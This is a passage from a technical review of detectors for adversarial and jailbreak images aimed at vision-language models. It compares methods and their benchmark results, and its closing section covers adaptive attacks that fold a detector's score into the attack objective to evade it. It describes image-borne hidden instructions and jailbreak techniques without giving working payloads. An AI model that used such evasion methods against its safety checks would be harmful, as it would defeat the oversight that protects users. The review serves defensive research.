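The detectors that need the least computation don't run the model. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) computes 51 numbers from each image and feeds them to a small classifier. Nine of the numbers come from the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Low frequencies are broad, gradual changes in brightness, and high frequencies are fine detail that alternates from pixel to pixel. Another 39 describe how strongly brightness changes between neighbouring pixels and in which directions. Two summarise edges and texture, and one measures how far the image is from a reference set of clean images.

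Yang and colleagues used 3,000 clean and 3,000 adversarial images for each of four attacks: PGD; FGSM, its one-step predecessor; C&W, which looks for a change just large enough to mislead the model; and DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial photographs. When training and test images came from the same attack, the best classifier, an ensemble of decision trees, was right at least 99.5% of the time.

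Accuracy was lower on attacks missing from the training data, falling as low as 86.17% for a small neural network trained on C&W images and tested on DAmageNet. The network's AUC on that test was 99.19, so its scores separated adversarial from clean images almost perfectly, and the lower accuracy came from using a threshold learned from C&W.

Yang and colleagues also offer a proof that these features make clean and adversarial images linearly separable, but it shows only that a boundary exists between one image and its own attacked version, which is true of any two different points. A detector needs a single boundary that works for all images, and the only evidence that one exists is the test results.

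Zhong, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *DE-FIVE*, get by with two Fourier statistics and no trained classifier. One is the ratio of high-frequency to low-frequency energy. The other measures how the image's content is spread over the spectrum:

$$\sum q \log q$$

where $q$ is each wave's share of the total. The pixel score is the average of the two. On the open model LLaVA-1.6, it reached an AUC of 87.25 for jailbreak images and 86.52 for images with hidden instructions. These instructions leave the model able to answer the user's question but change how it answers, for example by switching language, adding spam or taking a political slant.

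Yang and colleagues expect attacks to increase an image's high-frequency energy, while Zhong and colleagues cite earlier work that found a decrease. Both may be right about different attacks. The disagreement doesn't affect FeatureLens, which learns from labelled examples which values are suspicious, but it matters for DE-FIVE, which uses a fixed formula. Zhong and colleagues also describe DE-FIVE's second statistic backwards. They write that it approaches zero as the spectrum becomes more spread out, but two waves with equal shares give −0.69, while shares of 0.99 and 0.01 give −0.06. Anyone using the score would need to check on real examples whether high or low values are suspicious.

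### How the embedding responds to prompts and small edits

An attacker who wants CLIP to call a cat a dog has to control the image's similarity to two sentences. Doing so may also change its similarity to sentences about food, vehicles or landscapes. Vashagh and Razavi-Far based their detector on this possibility. It compares the image with 70 general prompts in seven categories (animal, vehicle, person, food, object, scene and plant) and condenses the 70 similarities into a "response profile" of 43 numbers.

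Thirty of these summarise the categories: the total, average, spread and maximum of the similarities in each, plus two measures of how strongly one category dominates. Eight more come from a graph that links prompts with similar text embeddings. The main one adds up the disagreements between linked prompts:

$$\sum_{(i,j)} A_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j)^2$$

where $s_i$ is the image's similarity to prompt $i$ and $A_{ij}$ is the strength of the link. Suppose the graph links "dog" and "wolf" with strength 1. Similarities of 0.25 and 0.24 add 0.0001 to the sum, while 0.25 and 0.15 add 0.01, a hundred times as much.

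Two numbers are squared Mahalanobis distances from clean images, computed on the similarities within the two strongest categories. Another two measure how far the embedding and the similarities move when the detector shifts the image slightly, blurs it or changes its contrast. The last number is the length of the embedding. As the formula is written, this always equals 1 because the detector has already rescaled the embedding to that length.

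A small neural network then classifies the profile. Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained it on labelled clean and adversarial images from three datasets, using three CLIP-style encoders and five attacks. The attacks were PGD, C&W, MI-FGSM (a version of PGD with momentum), AutoAttack (the set of four attacks that Croce and Hein assembled) and a "flow" attack that warps the image slightly. The pixel budgets for PGD were about 8/255 to 10/255.

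The table shows AUC for the ViT-B/16 encoder. The first figure in each cell is for a detector trained on the same attack, and the second is for one trained only on PGD.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | 99.59 / 90.35 | 98.23 / 93.40 | 99.52 / 98.71 |
| MI-FGSM | 98.58 / 95.07 | 96.98 / 94.06 | 99.77 / 99.50 |
| Flow | 99.91 / 96.60 | 99.48 / 92.30 | 99.68 / 96.56 |
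| AutoAttack | 99.01 / 97.84 | 99.44 / 98.52 | 99.87 / 99.81 |

Across all three encoders, AUC on unseen attacks ranged from 90.13 to 99.81. It dropped least on AutoAttack, as expected, because AutoAttack relies partly on a refined form of PGD. The detector worked fairly well even on Flow, which moves pixels around instead of adding noise to them.

A plain confidence score did better than the response profile in 6 of the 45 combinations of dataset, encoder and attack, all of them on Tiny-ImageNet. In one case, the confidence score reached 99.50 and the profile 91.68. The profile's main advantage is its consistency. On STL-10, it never fell below 95.38 when trained on the attack being tested, while the confidence score never rose above 91.22.

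It is less clear whether the profile beats distance-based detectors. Vashagh and Razavi-Far compared them only under attacks that also tried to evade each detector. The profile averaged 79.3 on CIFAR-10 and 83.8 on STL-10, against 69.3 and 75.2 for the best distance score. These results are weak evidence about attacks that ignore the detector. GeoDetect's scores were already at 100 on CIFAR-10 against such attacks, though with a different version of CLIP and a different attack.

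Vashagh and Razavi-Far also used PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 to test which parts of the profile matter. The last column shows the share of adversarial images caught when the detector wrongly flags 5% of clean ones.

| Features | AUC | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Categories only | 94.69 | 74.10% |
| Categories and clean statistics | 95.29 | 76.45% |
| Categories and graph | 96.71 | 83.95% |
| Categories and stability | 97.78 | 88.25% |
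| Categories, graph and stability | 98.55 | 92.20% |
| All 43 | 98.70 | 92.85% |

Stability helps most but takes the longest to compute, because the encoder has to process three extra copies of the image. The full detector takes 29 to 30 milliseconds per image on an Nvidia A100 processor. A version without the copies takes about 13, and distance-based detectors take about 6.

DE-FIVE's second score also depends on how the embedding reacts to edits, but these edits are far more drastic. The detector makes 50 randomly masked copies of the image with a mask ratio of 0.99, which presumably hides all but 1% of each copy. It combines the copies' embeddings and subtracts the original image's embedding to get a vector for how the embedding shifts under masking. The score is the cosine similarity between this vector and the average shift of 32 known malicious images.

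On LLaVA-1.6 this score had an AUC of 92.19 for hidden instructions and 92.89 for jailbreak images. Adding the pixel score raised these to 95.35 and 95.22, and results on Phi-3, another open model, were similar. Zhong and colleagues chose the weight of the pixel score by looking at the results, using 0.2 for hidden instructions and 0.1 for jailbreaks. This choice hardly matters, since a weight of 0.1 for both would have given 94.98 and 95.22. The small size of the test is more of a problem, because the hidden-instruction set has only 25 clean images and a single false alarm moves the false alarm rate by four percentage points.

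### Attention to an irrelevant question

When a language model generates a word, its attention weights determine how much each earlier token contributes, including the tokens that represent the image. In *PIP*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2024) found that these weights form a regular pattern when the model answers a yes-or-no question about a clean image. The question can be unrelated to the image. They normally ask "Is there a clock?", and the detector doesn't use the answer.

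Zhang and colleagues ran most of their tests on InstructBLIP, an open model that condenses each image into 32 tokens. As the model generates the first word of its answer, the detector records the strongest attention weight on each image token in each of the 32 layers, 1,024 numbers in all. A support vector machine, which finds a boundary between two groups of points, then labels the image clean or adversarial. They trained it on 5,000 clean photographs from COCO and their attacked versions, made with PGD at 8/255. Even a decision tree that used only two of the 1,024 numbers was right on 87.6% of images.

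On new COCO photographs, the full detector caught 96.5% of attacks and flagged 1% of clean images. On ImageNet photographs, it caught 93.8% of attacks but flagged 10% of clean images.

Zhang and colleagues also report a 10% false alarm rate on COCO when the attack targets the vision encoder instead of the language model's output. They attribute the increase to the mismatch between the attacks used in training and testing, but this can't be the cause. False alarms occur only on clean images, and a fixed detector gives those the same scores whichever attack is used on the other test images. The COCO figures for this attack are identical to the ImageNet ones, so one set may be a copying mistake. The change from COCO to ImageNet photographs is a more likely cause of the extra false alarms.

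Asking more questions helps somewhat. Zhang and colleagues trained two more classifiers, for "Is this in the United States?" and "Is this photo an action shot?", and flagged an image only if all three classifiers agreed. On ImageNet, this cut false alarms from 10% to 5.7%, but the share of attacks caught also fell, from 93.8% to 90.3%.

PIP also detected images from the 2023 attack on Google's Bard, which it had not been specifically prepared for. It caught between 98% and 100% of 200 such images on four versions of InstructBLIP. Each version needed its own classifier because the layout of the attention weights differs. Zhang and colleagues tested only models from the InstructBLIP and BLIP-2 family, which use 32 image tokens, so it is unclear how well the method would work on LLaVA-1.5, which uses 576.

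### Drawing the answer

When an attack makes a model describe a train as a birthday cake, a detector can look for the mismatch between the answer and the picture. *MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) gets a caption from the model, gives it to an image generator such as Stable Diffusion, and computes the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and generated images. It flags the original image if the similarity is below a threshold. In the train example, the generator produces a picture of a cake, whose embedding is far from that of the train.

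Fares and colleagues tried using CLIP to compare the caption directly with the original image, but accuracy was only 51% to 62% on a test where guessing gives 50%. They justify avoiding this comparison by citing evidence that models like CLIP handle word order and spatial relations poorly. Another possible reason is that several attacks work by giving the image an embedding that matches the false caption, so the two would also match in an encoder with the same weakness. Fares and colleagues therefore average the similarity over several encoders, and a later version picks the encoders and the generator at random to make evasion harder.

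This random version classified 90% to 99% of images correctly on four models (UniDiffuser, BLIP, BLIP-2 and Img2Prompt). Its accuracy was 85% on LLaVA, 81% on OpenFlamingo and 67% on MiniGPT-4, where three rival detectors reached 85%. Most of these figures match the best result from the 15 settings that Fares and colleagues tried, so an operator who picked a setting in advance would probably do slightly worse. Failed attacks may partly explain the low score on MiniGPT-4. If an altered image doesn't change the caption, MirrorCheck has nothing to detect, but the image still counts as a miss.

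The same limitation applies to successful attacks that leave the caption accurate. A jailbreak image may only make the model more willing to comply with a harmful text request. An attack might change the answer to one question, such as the price on a label, without changing a general description of the scene. Hidden instructions are designed to keep the answer relevant to the picture, and Zhong and colleagues found that MirrorCheck did poorly on them, with an average AUC of 71.79 on LLaVA-1.6 and 73.74 on Phi-3. It did best on instructions that change the language of the answer, possibly because image generators draw less accurately from captions that aren't in English.

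MirrorCheck is also slow. Fares and colleagues report about 15 seconds per image on an Nvidia A6000 processor: 0.2 for the caption, 5 for the new image and 10 for the comparison. They say cutting the generator's steps from 50 to 10 reduces the total to 1.2 seconds. But with a fifth of the steps, the new image would still take about 1 second and the caption 0.2, which leaves no time for the comparison.

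### Fainter changes are harder to detect

The PIP and FeatureLens teams varied the strength of the attack. The table gives the share of adversarial images PIP caught on COCO and FeatureLens's overall accuracy on a balanced set of clean and jailbreak images. Because the metrics and attacks differ, only the trend within each column is meaningful.

| Perturbation budget | PIP, attacks caught | FeatureLens, accuracy |
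|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 38.2% | |
| 4/255 | 82.8% | |
| 8/255 | 96.5% | |
| 16/255 | 98.5% | 86.8% |
| 32/255 | | 92.4% |
| 64/255 | | 94.8% |
| No limit | | 98.2% |

PIP misses most attacks with a perturbation budget of 2/255. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many of those images misled InstructBLIP, so some may not have. But LLaVA-1.5's scores collapse at the same budget, so an attacker often doesn't need a larger one. PIP was trained only on attacks at 8/255, so training it on fainter ones might help.

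The pattern makes sense for FeatureLens, because a weaker perturbation changes the pixel statistics less. The accuracy of only 86.8% at 16/255 is more worrying, because that is a lot of noise. Jailbreak images can be noisier still, and pixel statistics look most useful for detecting them. MirrorCheck should in principle depend much less on the budget, since its signal comes from the size of the error in the caption. Vashagh and Razavi-Far used one pixel budget per dataset, and Zhong and colleagues didn't vary theirs, so the response profile and DE-FIVE could perform much worse against faint attacks than in their headline results.

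### What each detector needs

| Detector | Access to the model | Examples of attacks | Extra work per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| FeatureLens | None | Thousands, for training | 51 image statistics |
| Response profile | Image and text encoders | A labelled training set | Three more encoder runs and the profile |
| DE-FIVE | Vision encoder | 32, plus some to set a threshold | 50 more encoder runs and a Fourier transform |
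| PIP | Attention weights | 5,000, for training | One more run of the whole model |
| MirrorCheck | Answers only | Some, to set a threshold | A caption, a generated image and a comparison |

Someone who uses a commercial model through its public interface could run only FeatureLens and MirrorCheck as designed. The other three need values from inside the model, which the company would have to compute. An outsider could calculate a response profile with an open copy of CLIP, but Vashagh and Razavi-Far always used the same encoder for the attack and the detector. Their attacks also changed CLIP's classifications, not the answers of a model like LLaVA.

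Zhong and colleagues call DE-FIVE "training-free", and Fares and colleagues describe MirrorCheck in much the same way. Neither method trains a classifier, but both still depend on examples of attacks. MirrorCheck's threshold is the one that best separates known clean images from known adversarial ones, and Fares and colleagues recommend recalibrating it for each choice of generator and encoder. An operator who has seen only one kind of attack could therefore set the threshold badly, much as happened with FeatureLens on DAmageNet.

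Some detectors are too slow to screen every upload. At 15 seconds per image, MirrorCheck would need about 417 hours of processor time for 100,000 images, while the response profile would need less than an hour on its faster processor. One solution is to run a fast detector on every image and a slow one only on the images that the fast one flags. Zhang and colleagues propose something similar for PIP, with one question for every image and the other two for suspicious ones. This reduces processing time and false alarms, but the slow detector never runs on attacks that the fast one misses, and PIP's single question missed 62% of attacks at 2/255.

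## Can the language model's internal states tell hostile images from unusual ones?

A photograph of a medicine bottle is harmless when paired with the question "What is the dose?" but could be part of an attack when paired with a different question. A detector that examines only the image gives both cases the same score. The language model combines the image with the request, so some detectors use its hidden states, the vectors that each layer computes for each token. Most use the vector at the last position of the input. In models like LLaVA, a token's vector can draw only on that token and the ones before it, so only the vector at the last position can reflect the whole image and the whole request. The detector can also stop the model before it generates any text.

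Nearly all of this work is about jailbreaks, so its tests include many hostile inputs whose pixels nobody has tampered with, such as a harmful request written across a picture. Good results on these tests are weak evidence that a method can detect a faint perturbation that makes a model describe a train as a cake.

### Signs of a refusal

Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, looked for signs that the model is inclined to refuse. They collected words that are common in refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot", and built a vector $r$ with a 1 for each of these tokens and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. At each layer $l$, the detector multiplies the last hidden state by the matrix that the model normally uses to score possible next tokens. This gives a list of token scores $h_l$, which the detector compares with $r$:

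$$F_l = \cos(h_l, r)$$

Suppose the vocabulary is "sorry", "cannot", "sure" and "the", so that $r$ is (1, 1, 0, 0). Token scores of (3, 2, 1, 1) give a similarity of 0.91, and scores of (1, 0, 3, 2) give 0.19. HiddenDetect computes the area under the curve of similarities over a range of layers and flags the input if the area is above a threshold. To choose the range, it compares a few safe and unsafe examples and keeps the stretch of layers where the two groups differ more than they do at the final layer.

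The method's AUC, averaged over two text and two image datasets, was 92.2 on LLaVA, 90.3 on CogVLM and 82.6 on Qwen-VL. MirrorCheck, which compares the picture with one generated from the model's caption, averaged 76.2, 73.7 and 68.7 on the same three models.

One weakness of HiddenDetect is that it relies on a refusal signal that successful attacks tend to suppress. Jiang and colleagues found that jailbreak inputs produced a weaker signal than direct harmful requests, and that the signal peaked in later layers, especially when the input included a generated image. Attacks succeeded more often when the peak came later.

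### NEARSIDE: one direction for attacked images

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Effective and Efficient Adversarial Detection for Vision-Language Models via a Single Vector*, learned the signal from attacks instead. Their detector, NEARSIDE, starts from pairs of inputs with the same request, one with a clean image and one with an adversarial version of it. If $E_i^{\text{adv}}$ and $E_i^{\text{ben}}$ are the last-position hidden states for pair $i$, taken from the model's final layer, the "attacking direction" is their average difference:

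$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(E_i^{\text{adv}} - E_i^{\text{ben}}\right)$$

NEARSIDE flags a new input with hidden state $E$ if

$$E \cdot \frac{D}{\|D\|} > t$$

where the threshold $t$ is the average of this projection over all the training inputs, clean and adversarial.

Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, and attacks move (1, 1) to (4, 5) and (2, 0) to (5, 4). The average difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so NEARSIDE multiplies the first number by 0.6 and the second by 0.8, then adds the results. The clean inputs score 1.4 and 1.2, the attacked ones score 6.4 and 6.2, and the threshold is 3.8. An input at (−7, 9) is far from all four, so a distance-based detector would flag it, but it scores only 3.0 and passes NEARSIDE. NEARSIDE can therefore avoid flagging an input that is unusual in a direction unrelated to the attacks. For the same reason, it will miss a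 new attack that moves the hidden state in a different direction.

Huang and colleagues tested it on RADAR, a dataset they built for this purpose from 4,000 pairs of clean and adversarial images. They made each adversarial image by running 5,000 steps of PGD on a COCO photograph, with a budget of 32/255. They kept a pair only if two automatic judges agreed that the model's answer was harmless with the clean image and harmful with the adversarial one, so RADAR contains only successful attacks. Half the pairs target LLaVA and half target MiniGPT-4. Each model has 500 training pairs and three test sets of 500 pairs, whose harmful texts come from different collections.

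The table gives three percentages: accuracy, the share of attacks caught, and the false alarm rate. The false alarm rate follows from the other two because each test set has equal numbers of clean and adversarial inputs. The last column uses the direction from the other model.

| Model | Test set | Own direction | Direction from the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | HH-rlhf | 84.4 / 78.2 / 9.4 | 64.3 / 77.6 / 49.0 |
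| LLaVA | D-corpus | 94.0 / 88.4 / 0.4 | 69.4 / 96.8 / 58.0 |
| LLaVA | Harm-Data | 71.0 / 43.0 / 1.0 | 74.7 / 71.0 / 21.6 |
| MiniGPT-4 | HH-rlhf | 99.4 / 99.6 / 0.8 | 77.8 / 66.2 / 10.6 |
| MiniGPT-4 | D-corpus | 81.1 / 63.2 / 1.0 | 80.4 / 80.6 / 19.8 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Harm-Data | 100 / 100 / 0 | 97.1 / 99.4 / 5.2 |

With each model's own direction, NEARSIDE averages 83.1% accuracy on LLaVA and 93.5% on MiniGPT-4. JailGuard, an earlier detector that alters the image in several ways and checks whether the model's answers diverge, scored between 46.2% and 58.1% on the same sets, which is close to guessing.

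On LLaVA's Harm-Data set, NEARSIDE missed more than half of the attacks. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the threshold, which they had fitted to requests from a different collection. Moving it to −13 would catch 87.6% of the attacks, with roughly 7% false alarms by the same calculation, but they found that value by looking at the test data, which an operator facing a new kind of request could not do.

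Huang and colleagues transferred a direction between models by fitting a linear map between the models' hidden states on 5,000 clean inputs, so they needed no attacks on the target model. With MiniGPT-4's direction, the detector wrongly flags between 22% and 58% of LLaVA's clean inputs. This suggests that the transfer was not a success, although they consider it one because accuracy stays above JailGuard's.

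NEARSIDE has a clearer advantage in speed. It takes 0.14 seconds per input on LLaVA, which is about 40 times faster than JailGuard, because JailGuard requires the model to generate several complete answers. Nearly all of the 0.14 seconds must be the model's processing of the input, which it has to do anyway before answering.

Fainter attacks were again harder to catch. On 100 LLaVA samples per setting, NEARSIDE caught 98% of attacks with no limit on the perturbation, 89% with a limit of 64/255 and 70% with a limit of 16/255. Huang and colleagues did not test fainter attacks. All their clean inputs paired a COCO photograph with a text from one of the harmful collections, so the false alarm rates are weak evidence of how often NEARSIDE would wrongly flag X-rays, screenshots or ordinary questions.

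### The jailbreak-related shift

A later method also uses a single direction but compares each input with itself. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, started from the finding that adding even a blank image to harmful requests made LLaVA-1.5 comply considerably more often. They took harmful inputs that the model had refused and harmful inputs that it had answered, averaged the hidden states of each group, and defined the jailbreak direction $d$ as the unit vector from the first average to the second. For a new input, they run the model with the image and without it, and measure how far the image moves the hidden state along $d$:

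$$s = (h_{\text{image+text}} - h_{\text{text}}) \cdot d$$

Dividing $s$ by the length of the whole shift gives the cosine of the angle between the shift and $d$. This cosine was typically above 0.3 for successful jailbreaks and below 0.1 for harmless inputs. A value of 0.3 is far above chance, since two random directions in the 4,096-dimensional space of LLaVA-1.5's hidden states typically have a cosine of about 0.016.

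Wei and colleagues use the measurement to correct the model instead of rejecting the input. If the cosine exceeds 0.2, their method, JRS-Rem, subtracts $s\,d$ from the hidden state. This removes the image's shift along that direction and keeps the rest of what the image contributed. Fifty answered and fifty refused examples were enough to estimate the direction. On LLaVA-1.5, the attack success rate fell from 76.1% to 11.3% for one set of adversarial images made using gradients, and from 77.3% to 12.2% for harmful requests paired with generated pictures from HADES, a jailbreak dataset. On clean inputs, LLaVA-1.5 lost half a point on MM-Vet, a test of general picture questions, and nothing on two other tests.

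The correction should help less when the text is harmless without the picture, as in "Demonstrate how to perform this activity" next to an image about hacking, because there is no refusal to restore. On LLaVA-1.5, the success rate of such inputs from HADES fell only from 67.0% to 35.3%. But it fell to 9.2% and 3.6% on the other two models tested, so the lack of a refusal to restore can't fully explain the LLaVA-1.5 result.

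Wei and colleagues argue that a jailbroken model still recognises the harm but fails to refuse. In their plots of the hidden states, the main axis separated harmless from harmful inputs, whether or not the model had refused, and the second axis separated refusals from jailbreaks. Many jailbroken answers also contained safety warnings. If they are right, a detector based on the model's recognition of harm would work better than one based on signs of refusal. However, the harmless and harmful inputs came from different datasets and also differ in topic and style, which weakens the evidence that the main axis reflects harm.

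### Unusual inputs and hostile ones

Collecting attacks to train a detector is laborious, and future attacks may look different. A detector can instead be trained only on harmless inputs and flag whatever doesn't resemble them. JailDAM, a 2025 detector, does this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses CLIP's image and text embeddings and then tries to reconstruct them. It should reconstruct the embeddings of harmless inputs well and others badly, so JailDAM treats a large error as a sign of attack.

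*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (Hua, Li and colleagues, 2025) showed that a simpler method beats JailDAM on JailDAM's own test. The method takes hidden states from a middle layer of LLaVA and measures how far those of a new input are from those of 414 harmless samples from MM-Vet-v2, a later version of MM-Vet. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for how much clean data vary in each direction. Its AUC was 99.36, against 95.50 for JailDAM and 80.50 for HiddenDetect. On FigStep, an attack that puts the harmful request into the picture as visible text, HiddenDetect's AUC was only 57.73.

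The 99.36 is less impressive than it sounds, because the harmless and hostile test inputs came from different datasets. All the harmless ones were the remaining fifth of MM-Vet-v2, about 100 samples, so a detector could do very well by recognising MM-Vet-v2. The Mahalanobis distance is well suited to recognising a dataset this way. The 414 samples used to fit it can vary in at most 413 of the 4,096 directions, and movement in any other direction greatly increases the distance. Almost any new kind of input would probably cause some such movement.

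Hua and colleagues demonstrated the problem on JailDAM. They trained it on MM-Vet as before, then added two unfamiliar kinds of harmless input to the test: medical images with questions about them, and text-only instructions.

| Harmless test inputs | AUC | Precision | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar only | 91.26 | 94.91% | 97.62% |
| Familiar and unfamiliar | 70.57 | 56.92% | 94.52% |

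Precision, the share of alarms that are real, would have fallen somewhat anyway because the second test contained more harmless inputs to flag by mistake. That doesn't explain the drop in AUC. JailDAM counts inputs with higher reconstruction error as more suspicious, and the average error was 0.099 for familiar harmless inputs, 0.158 for attacks and 0.166 for the harmless medical questions.

Hua and colleagues did not repeat this experiment with their own Mahalanobis detector. That detector also learned only from MM-Vet-v2, so there is little reason to expect it to do much better.

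### Adding the distance to known attacks

Their remedy, Representational Contrastive Scoring, asks which group an input is closer to. The Mahalanobis version computes

$$s(x) = \min_{b} D_M(z, b) - \min_{m} D_M(z, m)$$

where $D_M$ is the Mahalanobis distance, $b$ runs over the harmless datasets and $m$ over the malicious ones. A high score means that the input is closer to known attacks. Suppose a medical question is 9 units from the nearest harmless dataset and 11 from the nearest malicious one. It scores −2 and passes a threshold of 0, although a detector that used only the first distance might well flag it. A jailbreak at distances 8 and 3 scores 5. A second version replaces the two distances with those to the 50th nearest harmless sample and the 50th nearest malicious one.

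Here $z$ is the last token's hidden state, compressed by a small network from 4,096 numbers to 256. The network is trained to pull samples from the same dataset together and push harmless and malicious samples apart. Without this network, the Mahalanobis version's accuracy on LLaVA fell from 91.0% to 79.1%. When Hua and colleagues averaged the hidden states of all tokens instead of using only the last token's, AUC fell to between 73 and 76.

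They trained on 2,000 inputs, half of them malicious, and tested on attack types and harmless datasets that were mostly absent from training. The results below are for LLaVA-1.6. The two contrastive versions use its 16th layer, and their results are averages over 20 runs.

| Detector | AUC | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailDAM | 78.9 | 70.6% | 27.1% |
| JailDAM with a second, malicious autoencoder | 91.5 | 93.4% | 24.4% |
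| HiddenDetect | 90.1 | 79.9% | 16.8% |
| Contrastive, 50th neighbour | 97.7 | 94.1% | 10.1% |
| Contrastive, Mahalanobis | 98.6 | 97.2% | 15.2% |

The JailDAM rows are the best evidence that the contrast itself helps, because AUC rises by nearly 13 points with the same embeddings. But even the best detectors flag 10% to 15% of harmless inputs. On Qwen2.5-VL, the Mahalanobis version had an AUC of 98.1 and a false alarm rate of 24.2%. The ranking carries over to unfamiliar data much better than the threshold, which Hua and colleagues set using samples from the training data. They note that a stricter threshold could keep false alarms below 1%, but they don't report how many attacks it would still catch.

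They also justify the score as an approximation to the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an input is among attacks than among harmless inputs. Flagging inputs whose exact ratio exceeds a threshold catches the most attacks possible for a given false alarm rate. The approximation can be poor, so the case for the method depends on its test results. For example, suppose both groups are bell-shaped clouds of the same size and shape. An input at distances 1 and 0 from the harmless and attack centers gets the same score of 1 as an input at distances 10 and 9, but the likelihood ratio is about 1.6 for the first and 13,000 for the second.

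Contrast also depends on having relevant examples. With no examples of conversations that begin innocently and turn harmful over several turns, the detector classified them with only 11.2% accuracy. Five to ten examples improved its accuracy greatly. This is encouraging for operators facing a new attack, but they can only supply examples once someone has noticed it.

### How many of the attacks were adversarial images?

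The word "jailbreak" covers very different inputs in these tests, and only some involve changes to pixels.

| Test attack | What the image contains |
|---|---|
| RADAR | A pixel perturbation |
| VAE, also called VAJM | A pixel perturbation |
| HADES | Generated pictures or visible text; one variant adds a perturbation |
| MM-SafetyBench | A generated picture related to the request, visible text, or both |
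| FigStep | The harmful request as visible text |
| XSTest, FigTxt | No image |

Of the 900 malicious inputs in the contrastive test, 550 were text only, 150 were FigStep images and 200 used VAE. Huang and colleagues list only three samples from the VAE work, so those 200 inputs may pair a few images with many requests. The detector's malicious training images included no pixel perturbations, so these were new to it, but the table pools the results for all four attacks. The JailDAM test appears to contain no pixel perturbations, so the 99.36 result is not evidence about them.

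Averaging a detector's results across attacks can hide a complete failure on one of them. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports results on LLaVA separately for each attack. An adapted version of GradSafe, a detector based on the model's gradients, had an AUC of 100 on one attack, 76.80 on VAJM and 5.63 on UMK, where it nearly always ranked the attack as safer than the harmless input. Its average of 73.03 makes it look like a mediocre detector and hides both the perfect score and the failure on UMK. The paper's own detector scored at least 99.97 on all five attacks.

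### When almost every image is harmless

Suppose attacks are ten times rarer than in the earlier example of 100,000 uploads, with 100 among a million images, and a detector catches 95% of them with a false alarm rate of 1%. It raises 95 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so under 1% of its alarms are real. On a test with equal numbers of attacks and harmless inputs, about 99% of the same detector's alarms would be real.

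In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs is hostile, the chance that an alarm is real is

$$\frac{\pi \cdot c}{\pi \cdot c + (1 - \pi) \cdot f}$$

where $c$ is the share of attacks caught and $f$ is the false alarm rate. With $\pi$ at one in 10,000, the false alarm rate matters far more than the last few points of detection. Catching every attack would add five correct alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, or one in 10,500 harmless images. With the Mahalanobis version's measured rates of 97.2% and 15.2%, there would be 97 correct alarms and about 152,000 false ones.

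None of these experiments is large enough to establish a false-positive rate of 0.01%. The contrastive test has 1,000 harmless inputs, and each RADAR test set has 500. Ruling out a higher rate would take about 30,000 harmless images with no false positives, and the images would have to resemble what users upload, including medical scans.

How much false alarms matter depends on what the system does after an alarm. Blocking 10,000 innocent users to stop 95 attacks would be hard to defend, but running a second, slower check on 1% of uploads may be practical. JRS-Rem has an advantage because a false alarm only adjusts the hidden state, and the user still gets an answer.

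## Do detectors still work when the attacker knows about them?

Most of the detection rates reported so far come from tests in which the attacker tried only to mislead the model. An attacker who can also compute the detector's score can add it to the attack's loss, and so try to evade detection at the same time:

$$\min_{\|z - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; L(z) + \lambda \, s(z)$$

Here $L$ is low when the altered image $z$ misleads the model, $s$ is the detector's score (higher means more suspicious), and $\lambda$ is the weight the attacker gives to evasion.

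A detector's results against unaware attackers give only an upper bound on how well it works, because an attacker who knows about the detector can ignore it and do no worse. With a budget of 4/255, each of the 338,688 values that LLaVA-1.5 receives can take up to nine levels, so the number of possible images within the budget of a single photograph has about 323,000 digits. An ordinary attack finds one that misleads the model, and the test records whether the detector flags it. An aware attacker needs to find only one that both misleads the model and passes the detector, and there may be a great many.

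Detectors and other defences for image classifiers have often failed when the attacker knew about them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner got past all ten detectors they examined. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry broke thirteen more recent defences, even though the developers had tried to test them against adaptive attacks. Even an adaptive test gives only an upper bound on robustness, since a better attack might lower the result further.

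### GeoDetect's adaptive tests

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues tested GeoDetect, which measures how far an image's embedding lies from clean ones, on the task of matching photographs with captions. They tested two versions, one using a nearest-neighbour score and the other using local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). The attacker knew the model, the type of detector, the score it used and the rule for setting its threshold. The attacker still tried to disrupt the embedding, but subtracted 0.1 times the detector's score from the attack's objective.

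The table shows AUC for the image-only attack. The first figure in each cell is for the unaware attacker and the second for the aware one.

| Model | Nearest neighbours, Flickr30k | Nearest neighbours, COCO | LID, Flickr30k | LID, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 99.99 / 67.82 | 99.97 / 74.47 | 98.45 / 83.81 | 99.54 / 93.14 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 100 / 61.16 | 100 / 68.44 | 99.37 / 31.56 | 99.98 / 83.82 |
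| ALBEF | 99.75 / 51.38 | 98.54 / 71.53 | 94.99 / 71.78 | 91.80 / 89.86 |
| TCL | 96.10 / 51.27 | 98.01 / 74.19 | 90.88 / 77.15 | 89.32 / 88.70 |

The nearest-neighbour score went from nearly perfect to poor on every model, and on Flickr30k it was close to chance for ALBEF and TCL. Its best result against the aware attacker was an AUC of 74.47. If the scores of clean and attacked images followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUC would have to flag about 76% of clean images to catch 95% of attacks.

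LID held up better in most cases, but it also had the worst result in the table, an AUC of 31.56 for CLIP with the ViT-B/16 encoder on Flickr30k. An AUC below 50 means that attacked images usually got less suspicious scores than clean ones. This can happen because an attacker who is lowering an image's score has no reason to stop at the level of a typical clean image. Many ordinary photographs are somewhat unusual, so the attack can push an image's score below theirs.

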